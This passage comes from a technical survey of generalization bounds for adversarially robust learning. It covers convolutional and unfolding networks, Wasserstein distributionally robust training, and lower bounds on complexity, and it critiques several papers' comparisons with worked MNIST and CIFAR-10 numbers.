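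The match with the standard bound is also looser than it sounds. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky replaced tⱼ with the (2, 1)-norm in the second version of their paper. Their new proof rescales the rows of the data matrix by their norms, which requires fixed data, so Xiao and colleagues could not use it under attack. They call the difference minor because the two norms are close. The norms are close when each unit relies on a few inputs, but they differ by a factor of 28 for a unit with 784 equal weights. In the dense column, the attack raises the 2024 bound by a third by increasing R, and the change of norm raises it by a factor of 19.

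Xiao and colleagues also claim that their bound is strictly tighter than that of Mustafa and colleagues. In their comparison, they write the older bound with (2, 1)-norms in place of Frobenius norms, which would raise its entries to about 340 and 54. Mustafa and colleagues state their assumption as a limit on ‖W‖₂ and use a separate symbol for the spectral norm, which suggests that ‖W‖₂ is the Frobenius norm. If so, the claim is false for the dense network. However, covering a layer's output row by row leads to the (2, 1)-norm, so the larger entries may be safer.

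Even with (2, 1)-norms, the newer bound can be larger than the older one if a hidden layer is much wider than the input. The older bound has an extra factor of √d, but the newer bound uses the sum of absolute weights in a hidden layer, which can be √h times the (2, 1)-norm, where h is the width of the layer below.

Xiao and colleagues dismiss PAC-Bayes bounds as less tight than Rademacher bounds, citing Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky. This is correct for the version without an attack, because the (2, 1)-norm is at most √h times the Frobenius norm. It is not correct for the 2024 bound, which is nearly five times the PAC-Bayes bound for the dense network.

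### Convolutional and unfolding networks

All these bounds are for fully connected networks. A convolutional layer is also a linear map, but its matrix repeats a small set of weights, called a kernel, at every position of the image. Xiao and colleagues say their 2022 bound extends to networks with these layers, and they use it to study convolutional classifiers.

Covers of the weights extend easily to convolutional layers. The permitted matrices form a ball with one dimension for each distinct weight, so P includes each kernel weight only once. For example, a first layer with 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels on a CIFAR-10 image has 1,728 distinct weights, while a fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs would have about 200 million.

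For a convolutional layer, the bound must use the norm of the full matrix, because the proof uses that norm to limit how much the layer can stretch its input. The kernel's norm can be too small for this. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel with nine weights of 1/3 has Frobenius norm 1, but it triples the brightness of a uniform image.

Unfolding networks, which share weights in a different way, reconstruct a signal, such as a medical scan, from a small number of noisy measurements. Classical methods do this with an iterative algorithm that assumes some transform of the signal has few non-zero entries. An unfolding network turns each iteration into a layer and learns the transform from data. *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks* (Kouni, 2025) studies an unfolding network whose layers all use the same learned transform, a matrix with N rows.

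The bound on its adversarial generalization error grows like

√( N · l · log(1 + ε) )

where l is the number of layers. Kouni compares this with earlier bounds for deep networks, which grow like ε times the product of the layers' norms, and calls the new one tighter in both the attack radius and the depth.

The comparison is uneven, because Kouni also assumes that the network's outputs are bounded. Capping the loss gives the ordinary deep-network bound the same form, with the product of the norms inside a logarithm, where it contributes a term proportional to l. The unfolding network differs in that its number of weights does not grow with its depth. In a fully connected network with equally wide layers, the number of weights P also grows with l, so the bound grows about linearly in l.

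The result covers only one attack, a single step of ℓ2 length ε in the direction of the gradient of the reconstruction error, which Kouni uses in place of the worst perturbation. Like Gao and Wang's proof, Kouni's requires a positive lower bound on the size of this gradient. This condition fails when the network reconstructs a signal perfectly, but Kouni points to numerical evidence that suitable constraints avoid this case.

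In Kouni's experiments on real data, the measured generalization error followed the trend of the bound. Networks with a larger N lost less accuracy as the attack grew, and they outperformed a baseline that learns an orthogonal transform. The bound grows with N, so it does not explain the benefit of the larger transform.

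## Wasserstein distributionally robust learning

The attacker in the previous sections has a separate budget ε for each input. In distributionally robust learning, the attacker has one budget for the whole data distribution and can use it on some inputs and not others. This attacker is at least as strong as the usual one, but its worst case has a dual formula that keeps the data fixed, so the ordinary covering argument works again. *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances* (Lee and Raginsky, 2017) proved generalization bounds this way. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Tu, Zhang and Tao, 2018) used the same approach to bound the robust risk of deep networks, four years before the theorem of Xiao and colleagues.

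### Moving probability mass

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions P and Q measures how far probability mass has to travel to turn P into Q. A transport plan specifies how much mass goes from each point to each other point. The distance of order k ≥ 1 is

W_k(P, Q) = min over plans of ( average of dist(z, z′)^k )^(1/k)

where z is the starting point of a unit of mass and z′ its destination.

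Suppose P has half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and Q has half at 0 and half at 3. The best plan leaves the mass at 0 in place and moves the other half from 1 to 3. The average distance is ½ × 2 = 1, so W₁ = 1. Moving the mass at 0 to 3 and the mass at 1 to 0 would give an average distance of 2. For order 2, W₂ = √(½ × 2²) ≈ 1.41.

As k grows, the distance gives more weight to the mass that travels farthest, and it never decreases. The distance of order ∞ is the longest distance that any mass travels under the best plan, which is 2 here.

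Unless stated otherwise, the distance dist(z, z′) between labelled examples z = (x, y) and z′ = (x′, y′) is the ℓr norm of x′ − x when the labels agree and infinite when they differ, so the attacker cannot change labels. The Wasserstein ball of order k and radius ε around P is the set of distributions Q with W_k(P, Q) ≤ ε. The worst-case risk of a model is its largest expected loss over all distributions in the ball.

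### Per-input attacks as the ball of order ∞

The robust risk is exactly the worst-case risk over the ball of order ∞. If no mass travels farther than ε, each unit of mass ends at an input that the usual attacker could also have chosen, so the expected loss is at most the robust risk. Conversely, moving every input to its own worst permitted input produces a distribution in this ball whose expected loss equals the robust risk. (This assumes that a worst input exists and that one can choose it measurably.)

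Because W_k never exceeds W_∞, a ball of finite order contains the ball of order ∞ with the same radius. Therefore

robust risk ≤ worst-case risk over the ball of order k, for every k ≥ 1

Tu and colleagues prove this inequality directly, by bounding the distance between P and the distribution of attacked inputs.

The difference can be large. Suppose a classifier predicts +1 exactly when x > 0, and all examples have label +1 and lie at x = 1. If an attacker can move each input by at most ε = 0.1, it cannot move any of them to the boundary, so the robust risk is 0. If the attacker instead has an order-1 Wasserstein budget of 0.1, shared across examples, it can move a tenth of the mass to 0, which raises the risk to 0.1.

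| Order of the ball | Mass moved by distance 1 | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| ∞ | none | 0% |

A bound on the worst-case risk, like a bound on the surrogate losses of Khim and Loh or of Yin and colleagues, bounds the robust risk but not the robust generalization gap.

### The dual form

Searching over all distributions in a ball looks harder than searching over perturbations of one input. Duality reduces it to a separate search for each example and a search over one number λ ≥ 0:

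worst-case risk = min over λ of { λε^k + average over z of φ_λ(z) }

φ_λ(z) = max over z′ of [ f(z′) − λ·dist(z, z′)^k ]

Here f is the model's loss, λ sets the penalty for transport, and φ_λ(z) is the largest value of the loss minus this penalty that the attacker can reach by moving z.

One direction takes a single step. Let Q be a distribution in the ball, with a plan whose average transport cost is at most ε^k. For any λ,

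average of f(z′) = average of [ f(z′) − λ·dist^k ] + λ · average of dist^k ≤ average of φ_λ(z) + λε^k

This holds for every Q in the ball, so the worst-case risk is at most the right side for every λ, and hence at most its minimum over λ. Gao and Kleywegt proved the reverse inequality for upper semicontinuous losses, meaning losses whose value at each point is at least as large as any limit of their values at nearby points. The idea is that, at the minimizing λ, the attacker's best plan moves the distribution exactly as far as the ball permits.

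In the threshold example, the attacker can leave a point alone and gain 0, or move it by 1 and gain 1 − λ. So φ_λ is the larger of 0 and 1 − λ, and the order-1 expression to minimize is 0.1λ + max(0, 1 − λ). Its minimum is 0.1, at λ = 1, which matches the table.

### Linear classifiers and the ball of order 1

For linear classifiers the dual has a closed solution. Let the loss be ℓ(y(w·x)), where ℓ is convex and L is its smallest Lipschitz constant. The hinge and logistic losses both have L = 1. Let ‖w‖ be the norm in the dual exponent r* of the attack norm, and let the attacker move inputs anywhere in the space. Then, for a ball of order 1,

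worst-case risk = ordinary risk + εL‖w‖

Moving x by a distance t changes w·x by at most t‖w‖, and so raises the loss by at most tL‖w‖. If λ is at least L‖w‖, the penalty for moving is at least as large as the increase in loss, so φ_λ is the ordinary loss. If λ is smaller, the maximum is infinite, because a convex function approaches its steepest slope far from the origin, where the loss grows faster than the penalty. The best λ is therefore L‖w‖, which gives the formula.

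The table compares this separate penalty with Khim and Loh's worst-case hinge loss, which has ε‖w‖ inside the maximum. It uses w = (3, −4) and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, so the penalty is 0.7.

| Clean margin | Hinge loss | Per-input attack | Hinge loss + 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

An ordinary norm penalty is thus the exact cost of a shared budget, and adversarial training of a linear classifier is the milder problem.

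In the order-1 ball, for an example with margin 2, the attacker can move a share 0.1/D of the mass by a distance D, which raises the expected loss by 0.7 − 0.1/D. This increase gets close to 0.7 only if a tiny share of the mass moves very far. Pixel values between 0 and 1 do not allow such moves, so for images the formula is only an upper bound.

It is also only an upper bound for the ramp loss, which is not convex. With γ = 1, the most efficient way to raise the loss of the example with margin 2 is to move mass by 2/7, which lowers the margin to 0 and raises the loss to 1. A budget of 0.1 then adds 0.35 to the expected loss, while the bound is 0.7. A per-input attack of radius 0.1 adds nothing.

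The penalty εL‖w‖ does not depend on the data, so it cancels from the generalization gap, as it does for raw margins under per-input attacks:

worst-case risk − worst-case training risk = ordinary risk − training risk

The attack does not increase this gap in any dimension. For p = 2 and W = 1, with the MNIST numbers used earlier (60,000 images of ℓ2 norm 8.4), the complexity part of the gap is at most about 0.07. The dimension does affect the worst-case risk itself, through ‖w‖.

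### Covering the losses and the price

Most losses have no such formula, so a general bound has to control φ_λ for all models at once. Lee and Raginsky show that a cover of the ordinary losses is enough for this.

For a fixed λ, replacing the loss f by another loss g changes φ_λ(z) by at most the largest difference between f and g at any point. The transport costs cancel because both losses are evaluated at the same z′. Xiao and colleagues later used this inequality for intermediate adversarial examples.

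For a fixed loss, changing the dual variable λ by Δ changes φ_λ(z) by at most Δ·D^k, where D is the diameter of the space of examples. A fine enough grid of λ values therefore covers the relevant range of λ. Pairing each grid value with each element of the cover of the models gives a cover for all pairs of a model and a λ.

If every loss is L-Lipschitz, the optimal dual variable λ is at most L/ε^(k−1), so larger values can be ignored. The attacker can raise the expected loss by at most Lε, and since φ_λ is never below f, the term λε^k at the optimum is at most this increase.

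Lee and Raginsky assume a bounded space of examples and L-Lipschitz losses between 0 and M. They write C for the entropy integral, which is the integral of √(log N(u)) over all scales u, with N(u) the covering number in the sup norm. Let f̂ be the model with the smallest worst-case training risk. With probability at least 1 − δ, its worst-case risk exceeds the smallest in the class by at most

48C/√n + 48LD^k/(√n·ε^(k−1)) + 3M·√( log(2/δ)/(2n) )

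For k = 1 the bound does not depend on the radius ε. For larger k it grows without limit as ε approaches 0, although the problem becomes ordinary learning at ε = 0. With L = 1, 784 pixel values between 0 and 1 (so D = 28), n = 60,000 and ε = 0.1, the middle term is 5.5 for k = 1 and about 1,500 for k = 2.

This growth comes from the proof. The entropy integral over prices runs up to the largest change that a price can cause, even if the loss cannot exceed M. Stopping at M/2, as in the capped version of the deep-network bound, replaces the middle term by

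(12M/√n) · √( log(2LD^k/(M·ε^(k−1))) + 1 )

For k = 2 and M = 1 that is about 0.16. The dual variable is a single number, so covering it should add little to the bound, and almost all of the difficulty is in C.

The sup norm in C ranges over the whole space, not only the training points. Lee and Raginsky show why with an example in which the data are uniform on [0, 1] but the space is [0, 2]. One model has loss 1 everywhere, and the other has loss 0 below 1 and loss α from 1 upwards. No training point reaches 1, so the Rademacher complexity of these two losses is the same for every α, and ordinary training always picks the second model. A Wasserstein ball of order 1 and radius 0.02 lets the attacker move the top fifth of the mass to 1, which gives the second model a worst-case risk of α/5. At α = 10, this is twice the risk of the first model. The complexity of the clean losses therefore cannot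 control the worst-case risk.

The second loss in this example is not Lipschitz. Two other theorems in the paper relax that assumption.

- If one model in the class has a loss of at most C₀·dist(z, z₀)^k for some point z₀, the guarantee still holds for f̂, with a longer range of prices. That range grows like (D/ε)^k as the radius shrinks.
- With no smoothness assumption at all, a bound holds for every model. Its proof uses whole-number prices only, and rounding the price up adds as much as ε^k, which more data does not remove.

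The paper also evaluates its bound for a single neuron s(w·x) with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 and squared error. If s is the hyperbolic tangent, the labels lie between −1 and 1, and the inputs are as above, the complexity part of the bound is about 310. The bound falls below 4, the largest possible loss, only with about 370 million examples.

### Bounds for support vector machines and deep networks

Tu and colleagues fix the order at 1 and replace the Lipschitz assumption with a weaker one. For each loss f and each point z there has to be some constant λ with f(z′) − f(z) ≤ λ·dist(z, z′) for every z′. Let λ⁺ be the smallest constant that works at every training point. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

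robust risk ≤ training risk + λ⁺ε + 24C′/√n + 12√π·ΛD/√n + M·√( log(1/δ)/(2n) )

The training risk here is measured without an attack. C′ is the entropy integral evaluated at half the scale, and Λ is the length of the range that contains the optimal dual multiplier for every model. This range lies within [0, M/ε], so the term with Λ goes to 0 as the attack grows. Tu and colleagues explain that strong attacks make different models perform alike. The three classifiers in the first section performed alike at a radius of 1.9.

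They also claim that this term vanishes as the radius goes to 0. At radius 0, we can use the same large multiplier for every model. At a small positive radius, however, the best multiplier for each model is close to its own λ⁺, and these constants differ across the class. The range of multipliers must contain all of them, so it does not shrink to a point. A simpler argument works for small radii. The worst-case risk exceeds the ordinary risk by at most Lε, so the attack adds at most Lε to the gap.

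For a support vector machine (a linear classifier with hinge loss) with ‖w‖₂ ≤ W and inputs of ℓ2 norm at most R, the complexity term becomes 144·WR√d/√n. For W = 1 and the MNIST numbers, it is about 138, which is about 2,000 times the 0.07 given by the closed formula above.

The training penalty is also larger than necessary. Tu and colleagues set the transport cost of changing a label to 1, and their estimate for λ⁺ is the larger of ‖w‖₂ and twice the largest training margin. For a classifier with ‖w‖₂ = 1 and a largest training margin of 8, the estimate is 16, so the bound penalizes confident correct predictions. An attacker who only perturbs images cannot change labels, so the transport cost of a label change should be infinite. With that cost, λ⁺ is at most ‖w‖₂ = 1.

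Because this bound measures distance in the ℓ2 norm, the √d factor from the linear theorem also appears in the term λ⁺ε under an ℓ∞ attack.

For a deep network with l layers, the theorem uses the ramp loss with margin γ. With sⱼ and Fⱼ for the spectral and Frobenius norms, h for the largest layer width (counting the input) and 1-Lipschitz activations, the complexity term is

(288/(γ√n)) · R · h · ∏sⱼ · ( Σ √(Fⱼ/sⱼ) )²

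The proof of this bound uses a grid over all the weights as its cover, as in the proof of Xiao and colleagues. Without the constant 288, the bound is about 1,300 for the dense 784–100–100–1 network of the previous section, compared with 14 for the weight-counting bound with spectral norms.

The result is vacuous for every such network on 60,000 images of 784 pixels. If m is the largest margin the class can produce, this term is at least 650·m/γ and the average ramp loss is at least 1 − m/γ, so their sum exceeds 1 for every γ.

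Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be loose, both because they replace the true attack with the worst distribution in the Wasserstein ball and because they use covering numbers instead of Rademacher complexity. The comparison above supports the second reason for linear classifiers with fixed labels, where the gap has no attack term.

### Training with a fixed price

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) turns the dual into a training method. The method fixes λ and minimizes the average of φ_λ over the training set, with squared distance as the transport cost. For each example, the algorithm searches for the input that maximizes the loss minus λ times the squared distance from the example, then updates the weights at that input.

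Suppose the loss is linear in x with gradient w. Moving x a distance t in the direction that most increases the loss changes the penalized loss by t‖w‖₂ − λt². This is largest at t = ‖w‖₂/(2λ), so a larger penalty λ means a weaker attack. With ‖w‖₂ = 5 and λ = 25, every input moves by 0.1.

The penalty on perturbing inputs is fixed for computational reasons. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes slowly enough, a sufficiently large penalty makes the inner problem strongly concave, so it has a single maximum that gradient ascent finds quickly. This requires smooth activations, and the paper proves that the inner problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks. Even with smooth activations, the guarantee covers only attacks small enough to correspond to such a large penalty.

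Their generalization theorem assumes a bounded loss. With high probability, for every model and every radius ε,

worst-case risk over the ball of order 2 ≤ λε² + average of φ_λ on the training set + error term

The error term is of order 1/√n and depends on sup-norm covering numbers of the losses. When the dual variable λ is fixed, the proof does not require a cover of its possible values, so Lee and Raginsky's argument gives an error term without the extra factor λ in the published one.

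The right side of the bound is easy to compute apart from the error term, and it is tightest when the radius equals the root mean square distance by which the algorithm moved the training inputs. Another theorem shows that the average transport cost on the training set is close to its value on new data.

In their MNIST experiment, Sinha and colleagues trained a convolutional network with smooth activations, using a penalty parameter for which the inner problem was strongly concave on 98% of the training images. The certificate stayed above the measured worst-case test loss and was almost tight near the radius reached in training. But the plotted certificate omits the error term, so the experiment does not test the generalization bound. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the covering numbers may make the bound too large for security-critical uses.

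They suggest evaluating the dual on test images instead. The average over test images of the largest loss within distance ε is at most λε² plus the test average of φ_λ. This bound needs no complexity term because the test images were not used in training. It applies to one trained model on those images, whereas the other bounds in this section hold for a whole class of models.

Their method matched or beat PGD-trained networks against PGD attacks with small budgets. It did worse against large budgets, where the inner problem is no longer concave.

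### How large the ball has to be

In the results above, ε is the strength of an attack and stays fixed as the sample grows. A second line of work uses the ball to account for sampling error, and studies how large it must be around the training distribution for the worst-case training risk to exceed the true risk.

The first answer, by Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, was to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution. This requires a radius of order n^(−1/max(2, d)), the same slow rate as in Chu's bound. For 60,000 examples, n^(−1/d) is 0.33 in 10 dimensions, and in 784 dimensions halving this value would take 2^784 times as many examples. The survey *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) explains that this rate is essentially optimal for containing the distribution, but that the ball does not need to contain it.

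A linear classifier shows why. Suppose that the inputs have ℓ2 norm at most R and that the loss is a convex L-Lipschitz function of the margin. The losses of one fixed classifier then lie in a range of length at most 2RL‖w‖₂. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, its risk exceeds its training risk by at most

RL‖w‖₂ · √( 2·log(1/δ)/n )

A Wasserstein ball of order 1 and radius ε adds εL‖w‖₂ to the loss. This only has to match the sampling error of these particular losses, so a radius of R·√(2·log(1/δ)/n) is enough, which is 0.10 for the MNIST numbers and δ = 0.01. Covering all classifiers with ℓ2 norm W at once adds the complexity term 2R/√n, which raises the radius to 0.17. The radius depends on the input dimension only through R.

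A guarantee of this kind needs a radius that shrinks no faster than 1/√n. The training average of a single non-constant loss often falls below its mean by order 1/√n, and the ball can offset this gap only if its radius is of at least that order.

Blanchet and co-authors obtained the 1/√n rate in the limit of large samples with the dimension held fixed. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and co-authors obtained it for finite samples and linear models. Rui Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, extended it to general losses. (He is not the Gao who studied the FGSM loss.) For orders between 1 and 2 and a radius of order 1/√n, up to logarithms, every model in the class satisfies with high probability

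true risk ≤ worst-case training risk + a residual of order 1/n

The argument generalizes the one for the linear case. For a small radius ε, the worst-case risk over the Wasserstein ball exceeds the average training loss by about ε times the variation of the loss. This variation is the loss's Lipschitz constant for order 1 and the root mean square size of its gradient with respect to the input for order 2. Gao shows that the same variation controls the gap between the average training loss and the true risk, so one radius works for both steep and flat losses.

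This requires the data distribution to satisfy inequalities that limit how far another distribution can be from it in Wasserstein distance when the two are close in relative entropy. Gao then extends the result from one loss to a class of losses, using either covering numbers or a localized Rademacher complexity, which groups the losses by their variation.

Later papers removed some of the conditions.

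| Work | What it adds |
|---|---|
| An and Gao, 2021 | losses that are Lipschitz or smooth in pieces, and per-input robust optimization |
| *On Generalization and Regularization*, 2022 | measures of risk other than the expected loss |
| Azizian and colleagues, 2023 | no residual term, also for balls with an added regularizer |
| *Universal generalization guarantees*, 2024 | fewer restrictions on the transport cost, the losses and the radius |

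*On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) notes that Gao's method relies on properties of expected values and describes it as limited to orders 1 and 2. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, prove that at a radius of order 1/√n, the worst-case training risk is itself an upper bound on the true risk with high probability. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024) proves exact guarantees of this kind in a more general setting.

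These theorems concern the ordinary risk, but they also apply to attacks if the adversarial loss with radius ε meets their conditions. Suppose a ball of radius εₙ around the training distribution accounts for the sampling error. Perturbing each input by up to ε turns any distribution in this ball into one within ε + εₙ of the training distribution. Up to the residual, the robust risk is therefore at most the worst-case risk over the ball of radius ε + εₙ around the training distribution.

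These results remove the exponential dependence on the input dimension, but the constant in the 1/√n rate still depends on the complexity of the network class, which is the main difficulty for large networks. The guarantee holds for all models in the class at once, so the radius must be large enough to cover the largest sampling error in the class, relative to the variation of the loss. If the class contains the CIFAR-10 network from the first section, which has a gap of 49 points under PGD, any valid radius must raise that network's worst-case training risk about 49 points above its robust training risk.

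## Lower bounds and how tight the upper bounds are

The upper bounds for deep networks are all vacuous on a dataset the size of MNIST. A lower bound on the complexity shows how much of the upper bounds' size comes from the network class and how much from the proofs. Yin et al. and Xiao et al. each prove a lower bound for networks by finding linear classifiers inside the network class.

### Linear classifiers inside a ReLU network

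Yin and colleagues consider all ReLU networks whose layers have spectral norms with a product of at most S. Under ℓ∞ attacks, there is a constant c > 0 such that

Rad(F̃) ≥ c·S·( ‖X‖_F/n + ε√(d/n) )

where F̃ is again the class of worst-case margins and ‖X‖_F the Frobenius norm of the matrix of training inputs. If every image has ℓ2 norm b, the first term is b/√n.

The proof uses a fact from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky that the class contains every linear classifier with ‖w‖₂ ≤ S/2, as long as every hidden layer has at least two units. This follows from the identity t = ρ(t) − ρ(−t). Suppose the first layer has rows w and −w, and the last layer has weights 1 and −1. The layers in between can pass the two numbers on unchanged, since ReLU does not alter non-negative numbers, so the network computes w·x. The first layer has spectral norm √2·‖w‖₂, the last has √2, and the others have 1. Their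 product is 2‖w‖₂, which is at most S when ‖w‖₂ ≤ S/2.

Such a network gives the same output as the linear classifier on every input, so the two have the same worst-case margins. Adding functions to a class cannot lower its Rademacher complexity, so the linear lower bound applies with p = 2 and W = S/2. From the constants in that bound, we can take c = 1/(6√2), about 0.12.

For 60,000 images of 784 pixels and ℓ2 norm 8.4, with ε = 0.1, the linear theorem gives a complexity of at least 0.012·S from the images and at least 0.002·S from the attack, so the first bound is the stronger one. For the 784–100–100–1 network with spectral norms of 1, the covering argument gives an upper bound of about 480, which is 40,000 times the lower bound at S = 1. The true complexity could be anywhere between the two.

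### Frobenius norms and the missing dimension factor

The lower bound of Xiao and colleagues concerns the class in their own upper bound, in which layer j has Frobenius norm at most Mⱼ. They prove that for some activation function and some dataset, the complexity is at least of order

(B + ε)·∏Mⱼ / √n

where B limits the ℓr norm of the inputs. Their activation function is the identity, which makes the network linear. The first matrix has w in its first row and zeros elsewhere, and every later matrix has Mⱼ in one corner and zeros elsewhere. These networks compute every linear classifier with ‖w‖₂ ≤ ∏Mⱼ. The dataset consists of n copies of one input whose entries are all equal.

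The last line of the proof gives more than the theorem. It has the additional factor max{1, d^(1/2−1/r)}, the same one as in the upper bound, which is 28 for an ℓ∞ attack on 784 pixels. (For r < 2 the input should have a single non-zero entry instead, because an input with equal entries has too small an ℓ2 norm.)

A result for the identity function does not automatically hold for ReLU. The two-unit construction of Yin and colleagues extends it to ReLU but weakens it. A 2 × 2 identity matrix has Frobenius norm √2, so the result weakens by a factor of √2 per layer, or about 720 for a network with 19 layers.

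A chain with one active unit per layer avoids this loss. It computes M₂···M_l·ρ(w·x) with ‖w‖₂ ≤ M₁, and it respects every norm limit. The lower bound of Awasthi and colleagues for a single ReLU unit then applies with W = ∏Mⱼ. Take n copies of one input with label −1, and choose the input so that the unit's weights, the input and the worst perturbation all line up. The attacker raises the output of the unit as far as the upper bound allows, and the result is

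Rad(F̃) ≥ max{1, d^(1/2−1/r)} · (B + ε) · ∏Mⱼ / (2√2·√n)

So the lower bound carries over to ReLU networks of any depth, including the dimension factor.

The attack part of the lower bound holds for every sample. At least half of the examples in any sample share a label, and we can choose the sign of the last weight so that the attacker has to raise the unit's output on those examples. For any direction s, the attack then pushes the output to ρ(s·x + ε‖s‖), and for at least one of s and −s the average square of this output is at least ε²‖s‖²/2. With the best s, the complexity is at least ε·max{1, d^(1/2−1/r)}·∏Mⱼ/(4√2·√n).

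For the (1, ∞)-norm, the two-unit construction for ReLU weakens the lower bound by only a factor of 2 at any depth, because the identity matrix has norm 1 and the last layer has norm 2. Neither the upper nor the lower bound has a dimension factor in this case.

### Comparing the bounds factor by factor

The table compares the Frobenius upper bound with the ReLU lower bound, both for worst-case margins. The last column gives their ratio for the 784–100–100–1 network, which has P = 88,500 weights.

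| Factor | Upper bound | Lower bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1 |
| Input size and attack radius | B + ε | B + ε | 1 |
| Input dimension | max{1, d^(1/2−1/r)} | the same | 1 |
| Layer norms | ∏Mⱼ | ∏Mⱼ | 1 |
| Number of weights | √P | none | 297 |
| Depth, apart from P | √(log(3l)) | none | 1.5 |
| Constant | 24 | 0.35 | 68 |

The total ratio is about 30,000. Xiao and colleagues also conclude that their two bounds differ only in their dependence on width and depth, and that the other terms are unavoidable.

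That conclusion holds for margins but not for losses between 0 and 1, where the capped upper bound depends on the product of the norms only through a logarithm.

The factor √P depends on both width and depth. Without an attack, the peeling bound of Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir has no width factor, which suggests that the width factor in the adversarial bound is an artifact of the proof. For one hidden layer, one can show this by sampling units.

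Let f(x) = Σ v_j·ρ(a_j·x) have m hidden units, and let M = M₁M₂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the numbers |v_j|·‖a_j‖₂ add up to at most M. Draw k units at random with probabilities proportional to these numbers and average them with the right signs and scale. The expected value of the sampled network is f. Symmetrization and the contraction lemma show that some choice of k units gives a network within

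4MR/√k

of f at every input of ℓ2 norm at most R. This accuracy does not depend on m or d. Because it holds at every permitted input at once, it also holds at the intermediate adversarial example, and the worst-case margins of the two networks differ by no more than this.

A cover therefore needs to list only the sampled networks, which have about kd weights instead of md. Accuracy ζ requires k of order (MR/ζ)², and Dudley's integral then gives a complexity of order MR√d/√n, up to a power of log n, which removes the factor √m. Because the constants are large, this improves the scaling for very wide layers but not the numerical bounds for MNIST. The new bound is still larger than the lower bound by a factor of √d, in addition to the √d inside R.

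The argument does not settle the question for deeper networks. Two adjacent hidden layers of k sampled units each have k² weights between them, and this number grows so quickly as ζ shrinks that Dudley's integral no longer gives the rate 1/√n.

### Complexity and the generalization gap

Yin and colleagues argue that a lower bound on the complexity matters because, by a result of Koltchinskii, the largest gap between risk and training risk in a class is at least of the order of the complexity. As with linear classifiers, this holds only up to a term of order 1/√n. Both lower bounds for networks are also of order 1/√n, so this term is not negligible.

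In the dataset of Xiao and colleagues, all n training examples are identical. If the data distribution always produces that one example, every model has the same risk on new data as on the training set. The largest gap is then 0, but the lower bound on the complexity is still a constant times (B + ε)·∏Mⱼ/√n.

The attack term of Yin and colleagues has the same weakness. Their proof uses only the linear classifiers in the class, for which the attack cancels from the gap between average training and test margins. Any bound based on the complexity of margins must include the factor ε√d, but the theorem does not establish that attacks widen the gap by that much.

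Even a true lower bound on the largest gap would describe only the worst model in the class. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) calls the complexity of the whole class too coarse for models with low training error, because training selects from a small region of the class. In the next example, a learner does well with a single training point, far fewer than any bound for the whole class needs to become informative.

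### Limits that hold for every learner

Schmidt and colleagues consider two Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, one for each label, with centres θ and −θ. They show that a constant number of examples is enough for ordinary accuracy, but any learning algorithm needs order √d examples for robust accuracy.

To see where the difference comes from, let d = 10,000 and draw each coordinate of θ from a standard normal distribution. Add noise to each coordinate of an example with standard deviation τ = 0.6·d^(1/4), which is 6 for this d. The learner multiplies each training input by its label and uses the average of the results as the weight vector w. The table gives the approximate error rates for an attack radius of 0.5.

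| Training examples | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | above 99.9% |
| 10 | below 0.1% | 13% |
| 36 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

With one example, each coordinate of w is mostly noise. This noise is independent of a new input, so it largely averages out in w·x, but it accumulates in the attack penalty ε‖w‖₁, which sums the absolute values of the coordinates. The penalty falls to the size of the signal only when τ/√n is of order 1/ε, so n must be of order ε²τ², which grows like √d.

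A better learner could not avoid this. After n examples, the best estimate of a coordinate of θ is typically of size √n/τ when n is small compared with τ². If all these estimates are smaller than ε, the attacker can shift every input by exactly the estimated centre of its own cloud. Given what the learner knows, the shifted inputs then have the same distribution for both labels, and every classifier is wrong half the time. The largest of d such estimates is about √(2·log d) times the typical one, so this happens whenever n is below roughly

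ε²τ² / (2·log d)

At d = 10,000 this is less than one example, so the limit is informative only in much higher dimensions.

The uniform bound for linear classifiers gives a different result for the same problem. With weights of ℓ2 norm 1, the classifier in the direction of θ has a worst-case margin above 40 on almost every example. The inputs have length about 608, and the attack adds 25 to this in the complexity. With γ = 40, the complexity part of the bound is therefore about 32/√n, so the bound falls below 1 only when n exceeds 1,000. As d grows, the number of examples needed increases like τ², and so like √d, with or without an attack.

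The class-wide bound has the right order for robust accuracy, up to constants and a logarithm, but it is far too pessimistic for ordinary accuracy, where a single example is enough. In this model, the attack hardly changes the complexity of the class, but it prevents the learner from succeeding without uniform convergence.

### Overfitting and the law of robustness

A model that overfits gives another kind of lower bound, because any class that contains it must be complex enough to allow its robust generalization gap. The CIFAR-10 network in the first section is an example. More and colleagues prove that such a gap exists whenever a smooth model fits noisy labels too well.

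Their starting point is Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, which states that a model fitting noisy training data closely needs many more parameters to have a small Lipschitz constant than it needs just to fit the data. For the constant not to grow with n or d, the number of parameters must be well above n·d. Bubeck and Sellke assume that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a geometric condition. Wu and co-authors dropped this assumption and proved that the Lipschitz constant must be at least of order n^(1/d) for any distribution with bounded support. Bubeck and Sellke had left the connection to robust generalization open.

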